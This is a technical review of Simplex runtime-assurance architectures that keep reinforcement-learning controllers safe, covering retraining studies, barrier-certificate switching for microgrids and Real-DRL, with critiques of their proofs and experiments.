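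The weight of the penalty matters too. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained networks to fly a simulated drone in a figure eight with a safety filter, software that makes the smallest change needed to keep a command safe. The penalty grew with the size of the change. At the two smallest penalty weights, the average return was about 213 out of 250 with the filter but 11 and 31 without it. At the two largest weights, removing the filter made almost no difference to the return, but the networks still broke safety limits without it.

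All these tests remove the backup, which a Simplex system would keep. With the backup in place, hiding the consequences of unsafe commands may be harmless. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an ideal filter, which changes a command only if it would take the plant to a state from which no controller could keep it safe. A learner that trains behind this filter, and keeps it afterwards, can come as close as desired to the best performance of any safe policy. It does not need penalties or any knowledge of what its unsafe commands would have done.

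Neural Simplex does not meet the conditions of this theorem. Its recoverable region is defined for one baseline controller and may be much smaller than the largest safe set. The ideal filter also corrects only one command at a time, whereas the baseline controller in Neural Simplex may keep control for many periods. The network loses that time whenever it triggers a switch, so it still benefits from avoiding unsafe commands even though the plant is protected. Training with the real switching rule could also teach the network to avoid them, since the same loss of time would occur during training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a similar approach, training and operating robot policies behind the same filter so that they learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

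### Three retraining studies

Phan and colleagues tested the full procedure on a rover, an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas. In each study they trained a network, ran it inside Neural Simplex from thousands of random starting states, and let the adaptation module retrain it whenever the baseline controller took over. They then ran the original and retrained networks without the baseline controller, from the same 1,000 starting states, and compared the results.

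The rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 round obstacles, starting from a random place in a 10 m by 10 m area. Its network had already trained for 5 million periods. The decision module switched to the baseline controller at least once in 456 of 10,000 runs. The baseline controller drove for 70,974 periods in total, and the adaptation module made one update per period. In runs with a switch, the baseline controller drove for an average of 156 periods, or about 16 seconds, longer than the network's average run on its own.

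Phan and colleagues also continued the ordinary training, to see whether more of it would have had the same effect:

| Network | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
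| 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |
| 71,000 more ordinary updates | 108 | 224 | 668 | −12,448 |
| 1 million more ordinary updates | 108 | 78 | 814 | −9,485 |
| 3 million more ordinary updates | 78 | 43 | 879 | −3,320 |

Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 per 1,000, compared with 78 after 3 million more updates of ordinary training. The average return fell before it rose. One likely reason is that more runs timed out after the first 20,000 updates, and a rover that never arrives incurs the distance penalty for all 500 periods.

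Phan and colleagues attribute the advantage of retraining to its samples, which come mostly from states near the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes. Ordinary training instead starts each run in a random state. Damare and colleagues later retrained a microgrid controller using adversarial states, which are chosen to provoke mistakes.

For the pendulum, Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the initial training early, after 500,000 periods. The system switched to the backup in 28 of 2,000 runs, only one of them in the second thousand, and these switches produced 4,477 updates to the network. Tested alone, the original network issued an unrecoverable command in 976 of 1,000 runs, and the retrained network issued none.

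These figures imply that the network improved very quickly. If nearly every run of the original network led to a dangerous command, the 27 switches in the first thousand runs must have come mostly from the first few dozen.

They also under-trained the network for the artificial pancreas, stopping after 107,000 periods. Of the 10,000 runs that followed, 250 of the first 400 led to a switch to the backup controller, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. In 1,000 test runs, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time, and the retrained network never did.

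### How far the results go

The rover study is the strongest of the three because its network had already trained for a long time and because it compares retraining with further ordinary training. Retraining used 71,000 updates and ordinary training used 3 million, but the difference in new experience was smaller than the difference in updates. The adaptation module collected samples in every period, including those in which the network was driving. At roughly 140 periods per run, 10,000 runs would supply about 1.4 million new samples, enough to replace the whole pool of 1 million. The retraining updates therefore drew on far more new experience than the same number of ordinary updates would have. Retraining still did much better than the further ordinary training, which had both more updates and more new experience.

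The rover results also show how unstable this kind of training is. Another 71,000 updates of ordinary training cut the number of successful runs from 865 to 668. A network's measured performance can therefore change a lot depending on whether it is saved now or a little later, and Phan and colleagues report only one retraining sequence. The steady fall from 100 to 79, 43 and 8 is unlikely to be pure luck, but repeated trials could have shown how much the result varies.

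The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing. The network receives the rover's position as well as its sensor readings, so it could partly learn where these 12 obstacles are instead of how to avoid obstacles in general. Phan and colleagues say that the original network performed well, though not perfectly, in new obstacle fields. They give no figures for the retrained network.

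The pendulum and pancreas studies show that retraining can repair a poor network. They provide less evidence about a good network with rare faults, which was the original reason for retraining during operation. Phan and colleagues justify the poor pancreas network by noting that a real patient may differ from the model used in training. But they produced it by cutting training short, so the study does not test whether retraining can correct for a wrong patient model.

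Longer test runs also inflated the gains in average return. The return rose by a factor of 2.7 for the pendulum and 2.9 for the pancreas, but runs ended at the first unrecoverable command, so a safer network had more time to collect rewards. Average return divided by average run length rose by about 8% for the pendulum and 27% for the pancreas.

The pancreas report also lists 61 updates, although 250 runs led to a switch and each switch should cause at least one update. Either 61 is a misprint or the module updated the network less often than the described procedure requires. The printed reward function depends only on the patient's glucose level and has no penalty for triggering the forward test. If that function is complete, the study tests retraining in shadow mode but not the penalty for unrecoverable commands.

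There is no mathematical proof that retraining improves the network, and Phan and colleagues leave statistical bounds on the improvement to future work. An update could remove one mistake and introduce another, although reusing the old samples probably makes this less likely. The safety proof does not depend on whether the network improves.

The network still needs that protection. Eight unrecoverable commands per 1,000 trips would be far too many for a rover without a backup, even though not every such command ends in a collision. The two results of zero do not prove safety either, since 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per 1,000.

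## Barrier-certificate Simplex: a neural controller for a microgrid

The safety of Neural Simplex depends on its forward test. The rover's designers could derive theirs from a stopping distance, but the recoverable region of most plants is much harder to describe. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare and colleagues derive the test automatically from a barrier certificate, the same function used to prove the baseline controller safe. They use this test to protect a neural network that regulates the voltage of a solar installation, and add an adaptation module to retrain the network.

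### What a barrier certificate proves

A barrier certificate gives every state s a number h(s). The number is negative in every unsafe state, and while the baseline controller is in charge it cannot fall from positive to negative. Write g(s, a) for the rate at which the state changes under command a. As before, β(s) is the baseline controller's command and U is the set of unsafe states. Damare and colleagues set three conditions:

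1. h(s) ≥ 0 for every s outside U.
2. h(s) < 0 for every s in U.
3. ∇h(s) · g(s, β(s)) + σ(h(s)) ≥ 0 for every s.

The first term of the third condition is the rate of change of h under the baseline controller. The function σ is increasing and has σ(0) = 0; the simplest choice is σ(h) = h. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as h nears zero. With σ(h) = h, a plant that starts at h = 1 still has h of at least 1/e ≈ 0.37 after one unit of time, and h never reaches zero. Every state with h > 0 therefore lies in the recoverable region R.

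The braking vehicle's spare distance, which stays constant under full braking, works in the same way. Let d be the distance to the wall in meters and v the speed in meters per second, and set

h = d − v²/4.

This example shows that the first condition is too strong. A vehicle 1 m from the wall at 10 m/s has not crashed, so it is outside U, but its h is −24. Together, the three conditions would mean that the baseline controller can keep the plant safe from any state that is not already unsafe. The certificates Damare and colleagues computed don't meet the first condition either, because they are negative in some states within the voltage limits. The safety argument still holds because it uses only the second and third conditions.

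They tried two published methods for finding a certificate. One uses sum-of-squares optimization, which shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This method starts with the largest level set of a Lyapunov function that fits inside the safety limits, then enlarges that region step by step. The plant's equations must be polynomials, and an exact change of coordinates puts the microgrid's equations in that form.

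The other method trains a neural network with two hidden layers as the certificate. An optimization solver then checks the conditions, and if one fails, the solver's counterexample guides further training. The network takes on a trusted role only after the conditions are proved. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks such certificates at run time instead.

### Predicting the certificate one period ahead

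An earlier Simplex design from the same group also used barrier certificates. In every control period it computed the reachable set and checked that h was positive throughout that set, which is a lot of computation to finish within one period (assumption 5). Damare and colleagues instead predict the value of h directly.

Let η be the control period and h⁽ⁱ⁾(s, a) the i-th time derivative of h in state s under command a. The Taylor prediction of h after a time δ is

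ĥ(s, a, δ) = h(s) + Σᵢ h⁽ⁱ⁾(s, a) δⁱ / i!, with i running from 1 to n.

The prediction leaves out the higher-order terms. Taylor's theorem bounds the resulting error by

λ(a) = sup { |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(s, a)| : s ∈ A } × ηⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

where A is the set of admissible states, a box that gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. The bound holds only if the plant stays in A for the whole period, so the designers also need a smaller box A_r(a). They find the most that each variable could fall or rise in one period under command a, taking the worst case over all of A, and move the limits inward by those amounts. A plant that starts in A_r(a) cannot leave A before the period ends.

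The baseline controller takes over if

ĥ(s, a, η) − λ(a) ≤ 0, or s is not in A_r(a).

For the vehicle 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, h is 6. If the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², h starts to fall at 8 m/s, so the first-degree prediction for one second later is −2. The error bound is 2, so h could be as low as −4, and the proposed acceleration fails the test. Coasting gives a prediction of 2 with no error and passes this part of the test.

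The smaller box can be much more cautious. Suppose the admissible speeds go up to 10 m/s. A vehicle at that speed covers 10 m in one second, so with a one-second control period the lower limit on distance moves from 0 to 10 m. A vehicle 10 m from the wall then fails even if it is coasting at 4 m/s, because the limit assumes the highest admissible speed. Wintz and Sanfelice criticize the design for this reason in *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*. They also object that it handles only rectangular constraints, which is only partly fair, since the certificate itself can have a curved boundary. A shorter control period moves the limit less. At 3.2 milliseconds, the period in the microgrid study, the limit in this example would move about 3 cm.

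### What can happen within a period

This is a valid forward test. If neither part of it is true, the plant stays in A, so the error bound holds. The value of h at the end of the period is then greater than zero, and the plant is in R. The rest of the proof is the induction from the original design.

That argument covers the end of the period. Damare and colleagues also require the plant to avoid unsafe states throughout the period, and their proof of this has a gap. They treat ĥ(s, a, η) − λ(a) as a lower bound on h for the whole period, although it is a prediction for the final instant only. The published conference version has the same step.

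A small example shows the theorem is false as stated. A robot moves on the x-y plane, and its command is its velocity. An obstacle fills the region y < −x², so h = y + x² is a natural certificate. The baseline controller stops the robot outside the obstacle and moves it upward at speed |h| inside. All three conditions then hold with σ(h) = h.

If the robot starts at (−1, −0.5) and the network's command moves it 2 units to the right in one period, h is 0.5 both at the start and at the end, (1, −0.5). A second-degree prediction is exact here, so λ is zero, and the command passes both parts of the test if the box is large enough. But halfway through the period the robot is at (0, −0.5), where h is −0.5, so it drives through the tip of the obstacle.

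The repair takes little computation. The error bound is valid for any time up to η, so the decision module can take the minimum of ĥ(s, a, δ) over the whole period and subtract λ(a) from it. With the fourth-degree prediction used in the microgrid study, the module only has to minimize a polynomial in one variable.

The braking vehicle doesn't need the repair, because its spare distance never increases. The microgrid probably doesn't need it in practice either. A controller built to violate the voltage limit took about 130 periods to do so, so a dip and recovery within one period is unlikely. But this reasoning applies only to the microgrid, and the theorem is meant to cover all plants.

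### The microgrid and its two controllers

A microgrid is a small power network with its own sources and loads. It can run connected to the main grid or on its own, which engineers call islanded mode. Damare and colleagues simulated three configurations:

- Configuration 1: solar panels, connected to the main grid.
- Configuration 2: solar panels and a diesel generator, islanded.
- Configuration 3: solar panels, a diesel generator and a discharging battery, islanded.

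The controllers act on the solar panels' inverter, which turns direct current into alternating current. Its output voltage must stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, or between 465.6 and 494.4 volts. (Strictly, the limit applies to one of the two components that engineers use to describe a three-phase voltage.)

The baseline is a droop controller, a traditional design that adjusts the voltage in proportion to a power imbalance. In simplified form, the voltage v follows

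v̇ = v* − v + k(Q* − Q),

where Q is reactive power, the power that flows back and forth between source and load without doing work. Stars mark the reference values and k is a fixed coefficient. The certificates for this controller are polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms in the three configurations.

The advanced controller is a network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons. It receives the same two current readings as the droop controller. Damare and colleagues trained it with DDPG on a million simulated periods, which took about two hours. The reward was −1,000 for a command that triggered the forward test and 100 for a voltage close to the reference. In all other cases it was −100 times the squared voltage error. If the error is in kilovolts, the unit used elsewhere in the paper, even a voltage at the safety limit received a penalty of only 0.02. The network would then have learned almost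 entirely from the two large rewards.

The tests ran on RTDS, a detailed real-time simulator that the power industry uses. The neural network was too large to run inside the simulator, so it ran on a computer off campus. The round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2-millisecond control period, so every command arrived one period late. The delay does not weaken the forward test, because the decision module ran inside the simulator and could check each late command against the current state.

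### How early the switch comes and what the network gains

To measure how long before a voltage violation the forward test switches to the backup, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller whose fixed output kept raising the voltage. In 100 runs of configuration 1, the decision module switched after 127.4 periods on average, at 492.1 volts. Without the switch, the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2 periods, about three periods later. With the neural certificate from the conference version, the switch came about two periods before the voltage would have passed the limit.

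These are good results. The backup must take over some time before the violation to save the plant, so the time wasted may be even shorter than these figures. But the experiment covers only one fixed command in the simplest configuration, and the smaller box could be a bigger drawback for a plant with a longer control period.

The network was the better controller. Each figure in this table is an average over 100 runs, and both controllers started from the same states. A run counts as settled when the voltage comes within 1 volt of the reference.

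| Configuration | Network: time to settle | Baseline: time to settle | Network: mean error after settling | Baseline: mean error after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.11 V | 0.42 V |
| 2 | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.13 V | 0.51 V |
| 3 | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 0.15 V | 0.58 V |

The forward test never fired in these runs, so they measure the network's performance and not the protection.

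The advantage shrinks in unfamiliar conditions. When runs in configuration 1 began outside the range of the training data, the network still settled every time but took 108.7 milliseconds. The network trained for configuration 1 also worked in configuration 2, but its mean error was about 0.52 volts, which is 4.7 times its error in configuration 1 and roughly the same as the droop controller's. The network trained for configuration 2 did better in configuration 1, with an error of about 0.31 volts against the droop controller's 0.42. Damare and colleagues conclude that training on a more complex microgrid gives a network that generalizes better. That may be right, but they base it on only one pair of networks.

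### Searching for states that break the network

Adversarial inputs are inputs chosen to make a network fail, even though it behaves well on very similar ones. Damare and colleagues used a published attack that shifts a state slightly in the direction that lowers the value estimate, learned in training, of the network's chosen action. From 100,000 starting states, they found 8 harmful states in configuration 1, 6 in configuration 2 and 5 in configuration 3.

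All 19 led to a voltage violation with the network alone, but none did with the Simplex architecture. In every case, the decision module switched to the droop controller in time and later returned control to the network.

This search found few harmful states, but a stronger attack could find more. The safety proof does not depend on their number, but it requires the decision module to receive the true state. In these runs, the plant actually started in the harmful states. An attacker who instead falsified the sensor readings could give both the network and the decision module the wrong state, which would violate assumption 4.

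### Retraining on the backup's commands

The adaptation module could also retrain the network after each switch. Damare and colleagues compared two ways of collecting samples while the droop controller was in charge. In shadow-mode retraining, the method from Neural Simplex, the module simulates the command the network would have given. In off-policy retraining, it records the droop controller's command and the state that actually followed. Both methods also store the network's dangerous command with its penalty.

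They report that the two methods brought comparable benefits but give no separate figures. They prefer the off-policy method because it needs no simulation. Its samples also come from the plant itself, so errors in the model cannot affect them. The conference version uses only this method.

Imitation, which worried Phan and colleagues, is a smaller risk here because a droop controller regulates voltage fairly well. The result is also consistent with the failures of replacement training on the pendulum, because the training pool here includes the network's own dangerous commands.

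For each configuration, the network went through the harmful states one after another, keeping its updates from one to the next. The return rule requires a safety margin of m periods. When the retrained network ran alone, some of the states still caused violations with m = 2, but none did with m = 3 or 4.

A larger m keeps the backup in control for longer, so it also produces more samples for retraining. The backup was in control for a total of 40 to 56 periods per configuration with m = 2, 70 to 88 with m = 3, and 95 to 128 with m = 4. The extra retraining probably caused the difference, and the margin itself may have had no effect.

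Damare and colleagues tested the retrained networks on the same states used to retrain them. The test shows that retraining can remove a known weakness, but not that a new search would find fewer harmful states. They report no such search. On random starting states, retraining cut the settling time from 67.5 to 60.4 milliseconds in configuration 1 and by 13% in configuration 3, a surprisingly large gain from so few periods.

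Retraining on a laptop was almost fast enough to finish by the time the return rule allowed the network to resume control. On average, it finished 0.285 milliseconds late, less than a tenth of a control period.

### The rule for returning control

Damare and colleagues return control to the network when

h(s) ≥ mη |ḣ(s)|

and the state lies in a box shrunk by m periods' worth of movement, using the worst case over all commands. The idea is that h should stay positive for m periods if it keeps changing at its current rate. They call the rule a heuristic and argue that it cannot affect safety.

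But the current rate is the rate under the baseline controller, and the network's unchecked first command can change it. The rule doesn't by itself exclude commands from which the system can't recover, as it would need to.

Suppose the vehicle is 50 m from the wall, travelling at 14 m/s with the brakes fully on, and speeds of up to 20 m/s are admissible. It needs 49 m to stop, so h is 1. Full braking keeps h constant, so ḣ is 0 and the inequality holds for any m. With m = 2 and a period of one second, the smaller box requires a distance of more than 40 m and a speed between 4 and 16 m/s. The vehicle meets both limits, so the network gets control back. If the network accelerates at 2 m/s², then one second later the vehicle is 35 m from the wall at 16 m/s and needs 64 m to stop. The brakes come on again, but the vehicle hits the wall at nearly 11 m/s.

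Computing ḣ for the network's proposed command would prevent this crash, because that command would make h fall at 28 m/s. Running the full forward test on the command is better still, since the test includes the error bound. Damare and colleagues mention a third option, using the largest rate of change anywhere in the admissible region, but note that it could keep the backup in control for longer than they want.

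None of the 19 adversarial runs ended in a violation after control returned. The microgrid's voltage changes only slightly in one period, so a single bad command does less damage there than a full second of acceleration. The heuristic is therefore reasonable for this plant, but it is not a general guarantee.

Wintz and Sanfelice give a switching rule that accounts for the unproven controller's behavior, and they prove that the rule is safe. That controller regains control if h is above a threshold, or if h would rise fast enough under its commands. It loses control when h is below a lower threshold and is not rising fast enough. At the edge of the safe set, the controller in charge must therefore keep h from falling. The gap between the two sets of thresholds prevents rapid switching.

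In one of their simulations, the unproven controller plans the vehicle's route by repeated optimization, and random computing delays make the vehicle enter a forbidden disk. Under their rule, the vehicle stays outside the disk. But their proof assumes that the switch can act at any instant. In a system that decides once per period, like the microgrid's, the designer would have to set the thresholds high enough to cover anything that could happen before the next decision.

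### Allowing for an imperfect model

The 2022 design assumes that the plant's equations are exact. Damare and colleagues derived the certificate and the forward test from a model that ignores the dynamics of the transmission lines, which the RTDS simulator includes. Over 100 runs under the droop controller, the model's voltages differed from the simulator's by at most 0.38 volts in configuration 1 and 1.4 volts in configuration 3. Both figures are smaller than the 2.3-volt margin that remained when the system switched away from the unsafe controller in configuration 1, which helps explain why the tests succeeded. But the 2022 proof does not account for the difference between the model and the simulator.

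The journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), replaces the exact model with an approximate one that has a known error bound. According to a Stony Brook University notice (2023) about Damare's thesis proposal, the definition of the certificate, the switching condition and the method for deriving the certificate must all account for this bound.

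The wet road from the first section shows why the certificate itself must change. Suppose the designers know only that full braking gives between 1 and 2 m/s². The old certificate, d − v²/4, no longer works because it can decrease when braking is weak. They can replace it with d − v²/2, which never decreases under full braking in that range. This function equals 2 when the vehicle is 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and would equal −2 after one second of coasting. The forward test therefore rejects the coasting command, which would have led to a crash on the wet road. It also rejects the command on a dry road, where coasting for that second would be safe.

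The journal version also covers hybrid systems, whose equations change when the plant switches modes. A battery, for example, behaves differently when charging and discharging, and the 2022 experiments had to keep it in one mode throughout. In their notes on the 2024 preprint of this version, Damare and colleagues list a correctness proof for the hybrid extension, a combination of the two extensions, and new experiments on a complex model of a real microgrid. They report that the system stayed safe under adversarial attack with only approximate equations, and that it still switched away from an unsafe controller only a few periods before a violation would have occurred. The guarantee now depends on the error bound, which someone must establish before the system runs.

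## Real-DRL: learning on the real machine under a physics-based teacher

The model error of a walking robot is hard to bound because the robot may step onto ice or loose stones, or get kicked. Since 2024, a group that includes Lui Sha, who helped design the original Simplex architecture, has built Simplex systems for such machines. Their baseline controller, which they call the teacher, computes a new control law from the latest sensor readings each time it takes over. The neural network, which they call the student, learns from the teacher's commands as well as its own.

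The group has two reasons for this design. The first is that a network trained in a simulator meets different friction, delays and motor behavior on the real machine. Engineers can randomize these in the simulator, but only within the range they think of. Learning on the real machine avoids this problem but exposes the machine to the network's mistakes, so the network needs a backup. The second reason is that the backup also depends on a model. If the surroundings change the dynamics enough, a baseline controller with a fixed model can fail, as it would on the wet road.

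### From correcting a trained network to learning from scratch

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) started with a student trained in a simulator. The student's command was the sum of a fixed linear rule, derived from a physics model, and a learned correction. The teacher took over when an energy-like function of the state reached a threshold, and kept control for a fixed number of periods, ten on their robot. During that time, the teacher's commands replaced the student's in the training data. The fixed duration gave the teacher time to bring the plant well inside the safe region and to supply enough good samples.

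A year later, *Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) added limits on the teacher's commands and recalculated the rewards to match those commands. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) added a depth camera and route planning for a simulated four-legged robot.

The latest version, *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), makes the initial training optional, so an untrained deep reinforcement learning (DRL) student can start learning on the plant itself. It stores the teacher's experience separately from the student's.

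### The trigger and the buffer zone

Real-DRL uses two sets of states, one inside the other:

- The safety set S contains the states with −c < Cs < c. The matrix C picks out the quantities that matter for safety, and c lists their limits.
- The self-learning space L contains the states with −ηc < Cs < ηc. Here η is a fraction between 0 and 1, not the control period as in the barrier-certificate design.

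One test plant is a cart-pole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. Its safety limits are 1 m from the center for the cart and 1 radian from upright for the pole. With η = 0.7, the student controls the cart until it is 0.7 m from the center or the pole leans by 0.7 radians. The teacher then takes over and keeps control until the state is back in L. The buffer zone between these thresholds and the safety limits allows time for sensing, computing and motor response.

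The decision module, which Mao and colleagues call the trigger, checks only the state, not the student's proposed command, much like the crudest forward test, which uses a shrunken region. The buffer must therefore be wide enough for the worst command the student could give. On the cart-pole, the buffer is 0.3 m wide. A cart at the highest listed speed, 3 m/s, moves 6 cm in a control period of 0.02 s, so it cannot cross the buffer in one period. Mao and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the width.

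Real-DRL's teacher takes control and returns it at the same boundary, so control can flip back and forth near it, unlike in Neural Simplex. The 2024 design had a fixed teaching period that helped prevent this, but Real-DRL no longer has one.

### How the teacher computes a control law

When the state leaves L at time k, the teacher goes through four steps:

1. It puts the measured state s(k) into the plant's equations. This gives two matrices, A and B, which approximate how the state and the command determine the next state.
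2. It sets a target s* = χs(k), where χ is a fraction. With χ = 0.3, a cart at 0.7 m gets a target of 0.21 m.
3. It draws a patch around the target, containing the states with −θc < C(s − s*) < θc. With θ = 0.5, the cart's patch runs from −0.29 m to 0.71 m.
4. It solves a set of linear matrix inequalities for a matrix F, and then uses the command F(s − s*) until the state is back in L.

The solver also produces a matrix P that defines an energy-like function W = eᵀPe, where e = s − s* is the offset from the target. The inequalities ensure that the region W < 1 fits inside the patch, that the teacher's commands stay within their limits, and that W shrinks when the model is accurate.

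The model is never exact, so Mao and colleagues write the real dynamics as

e(t+1) = A e(t) + B a(t) + h(e(t)),

where h is everything the model leaves out. They assume that hᵀPh ≤ κ throughout the patch. The inequalities then give

W(t+1) < αW(t) + (1 + φ)κ/φ,

with α between 0 and 1 and φ > 0, both chosen by the designer. The first term pulls the state toward the target, and the second is the most that the mismatch can add in one period.

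### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem promises that, from the takeover until the state returns to L, the state stays in S and the teacher's commands stay within their limits. It also promises that the return takes a finite number of periods. Besides the bound on mismatch and a solution to the matrix inequalities, it requires two conditions on the settings:

η < θ + χη < 1

(1 + φ)κ / ((1 − α)φ) < (1 − χ)²η² / θ²

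The left half of the first condition makes the patch large enough to contain the state at which the teacher takes over, and the right half keeps the patch inside S. The second condition ensures that the mismatch cannot keep the state outside L forever.

On the cart-pole, α = 0.9, φ = 0.01 and κ = 0.0008, so W in the next period is less than 0.9W + 0.081. The state is certain to be in L once W is at most 0.960. Starting from W = 1, the bound falls to 0.981, 0.964 and 0.948, so the teacher needs at most three periods, or 0.06 seconds, to bring the state into L.

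The earlier versions assumed a limit on how quickly the mismatch changes from one state to another. According to their theorems, W shrinks by a fixed factor in every period, which can hold only if the mismatch is zero at the target. But the target is usually not a resting point. For example, a leaning pole falls if the cart does nothing. Real-DRL's assumption is better because κ can account for a nonzero mismatch at the target.

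The new bound is hard to check in advance, though. It weights the mismatch by P, and the solver computes P only when the teacher takes over, after the designers have chosen κ. The same physical disturbance can therefore satisfy the bound at one takeover and violate it at the next.

The theorem also does not show that the inequalities have a solution at every state where the teacher might have to take over. The original Simplex design settles this before the plant runs. In Real-DRL, the solver could fail just when the plant needs a backup, and the published pseudocode has no step for that case.

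### The published settings do not satisfy the theorem

In fact, the inequalities have no solution for any of the settings that Mao and colleagues list. Take a safety limit cᵢ on a single coordinate of the state, and let Q be the inverse of P. One inequality requires Qᵢᵢ < θ²cᵢ². Another requires Qᵢᵢ > n·sᵢ², where n is the number of coordinates. When the teacher takes over because of this coordinate, sᵢ is at least ηcᵢ in size, so both can hold only if

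√n · η < θ.

The cart-pole has four coordinates, which gives 1.4 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The robots have ten, which gives about 1.9 on the left and 0.3 on the right.

The second inequality is stricter than necessary. It is meant to ensure that W starts below 1, which a standard matrix inequality can express exactly. The requirement then becomes (1 − χ)η < θ, the left half of the theorem's first condition. The cart-pole narrowly satisfies this requirement (0.49 < 0.5).

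The robots' settings still fail, although Mao and colleagues state that they satisfy both conditions. The patch does not contain the teacher's starting state for either the simulated robot (0.51 against 0.3) or the real one (0.42 against 0.3). The paper also gives a second value of η for the real robot, 0.3 instead of 0.6, which passes the first condition but fails the second (0.77 against 0.49).

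The cart-pole passes only narrowly, which leaves another gap. The proof assumes that the teacher takes over exactly on the boundary of L, but a sampled system usually detects the crossing a little late. The patch covers positions only up to 0.714 m from the center, 1.4 cm past the boundary. A cart that crosses the boundary at more than about 0.7 m/s can be outside the patch by the next measurement.

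These problems look fixable with a larger patch and a better starting inequality. But the experiments cannot have used the inequalities and settings exactly as printed, so they test an implementation and do not confirm the theorem.

### What the updated model can follow

The teacher updates its "real-time physics model" from the robot's current state, but it does not learn about the ground under the robot. For the four-legged robots, the only part of the model that changes between takeovers is a rotation matrix that depends on the robot's roll, pitch and yaw. The matrix B, which describes the effect of commanded accelerations, is the same on concrete and on ice. The cart-pole model likewise updates with the pole's angle and speed but contains no friction.

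The update therefore corrects for a change in the plant's own position or motion. This matters when a robot tilts, because a model that assumes a level body would then be wrong. But ice, stones and extra weight are part of the mismatch h, and the guarantee holds only if κ covers them. In the vehicle example, measuring the speed again would not reveal that the road is wet.

Mao and colleagues propose a further correction for when the mismatch exceeds κ. The teacher compares the measured state e with the state ê that the model predicted, and adds a command a′ chosen so that

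B a′ ≈ e − ê.

The extra command has the wrong sign. Suppose the model predicts that a braking vehicle will slow to 3 m/s, but the sensors read 3.5 m/s. The extra command should subtract 0.5 m/s, and this formula would add it. With the sign reversed, the extra command could cancel a steady disturbance such as weak brakes, but it would still react one period late and could push the total command beyond the limits the theorem assumes.

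### The time to solve the inequalities

The robots' control period is 33.3 milliseconds. Mao and colleagues wrote a fast solver in C and timed it on the inequalities for the simulated robot. It took 13.8 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 33.3 on a small PC, 35.7 on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for robots, and 149.9 on a Raspberry Pi.

The Real-DRL paper describes the solver as well suited to devices with limited computing power, and elsewhere calls delays of 10 to 40 milliseconds negligible. Both claims are too generous for this robot, because only the desktop finishes with time to spare and the Raspberry Pi needs more than four control periods.

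The 2024 design by Cao and colleagues sensibly works around this by running the solver continuously alongside the student, so a recent control law is always ready. However, that law was computed for a slightly older state, and the inequalities in their theorem contain no term for the delay.

Real-DRL's equations and pseudocode also differ on when the teacher starts. In the equations, the student gives one more command after the state reaches the boundary, which would give the solver a full period, while in the pseudocode the teacher acts at once. The proof requires the pseudocode's version because it assumes that W starts shrinking immediately.

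### Two stores of experience

The student learns with an off-policy method such as DDPG and draws its samples from two replay buffers. One holds samples collected while the student controls the machine inside L. The other holds the teacher's samples, each with the state, the teacher's command, the next state and the reward.

Dangerous situations are rare, so a random draw from a single store would contain few of them. Real-DRL therefore draws more of the teacher's samples as the plant gets closer to danger. It measures closeness with a function V(s), which is 0 at the goal and reaches 1 on the surface of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside S. In a batch of N samples, the number from the teacher's store is

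min{N, ⌈N(ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂)⌉},

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are chosen by the designer.

On the cart-pole, N = 512, ρ₁ = 10 and ρ₂ = 0.1. If the cart is at rest 0.2 m from the center with the pole upright, V is 0.2² = 0.04. The teacher's share is then 10 × 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.5, so 256 samples come from each store. At the center, 52 samples come from the teacher's store. At 0.3 m, V is 0.09 and all 512 samples come from the teacher's store, although the cart is less than halfway to the inner boundary.

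The simulated robot has very different settings, ρ₁ = 0.01 and ρ₂ = 0.05. The number of teacher samples rises only from 26 at the goal to 31 at V = 1, so their share is nearly fixed at 5 or 6%.

Mao and colleagues tested the sampling method on a cart-pole track with two friction levels, the rarer of which made up 10% of the learning environment. They then switched off the teacher and tested the students at the rarer level, where the student with two stores was much safer than the student with one. According to their conference slides, the single-store student stayed safe at the common level but failed at the rare one.

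This supports giving rare experience more weight, but it does not show that the share of such experience should depend on the current danger, because the experiment had no student with two stores and a fixed share.

### Tests on the cart-pole and on robots

The cart-pole tests provide some evidence that updating the control law helps. Cao and colleagues compared the runtime learning machine with Simplex systems whose baseline controller had a fixed model. They added friction outside the range of the initial training and randomly disturbed the student's commands. In the first episode, from two starting states, only the runtime learning machine kept the plant in the safety set. The fixed-model systems also didn't learn from the teacher, but learning has little time to take effect in one episode, so the control law is the more likely cause.

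Mao and colleagues compared the two kinds of model most directly in a simulator, on rough ground covered with loose stones, running the teacher once with a fixed model and once with an updated one. The teacher failed to keep the robot safe with the fixed model but succeeded with the updated one, even when the robot was suddenly kicked. They present this result as a video, without a count of runs or falls, so it shows that the update can help but not how often.

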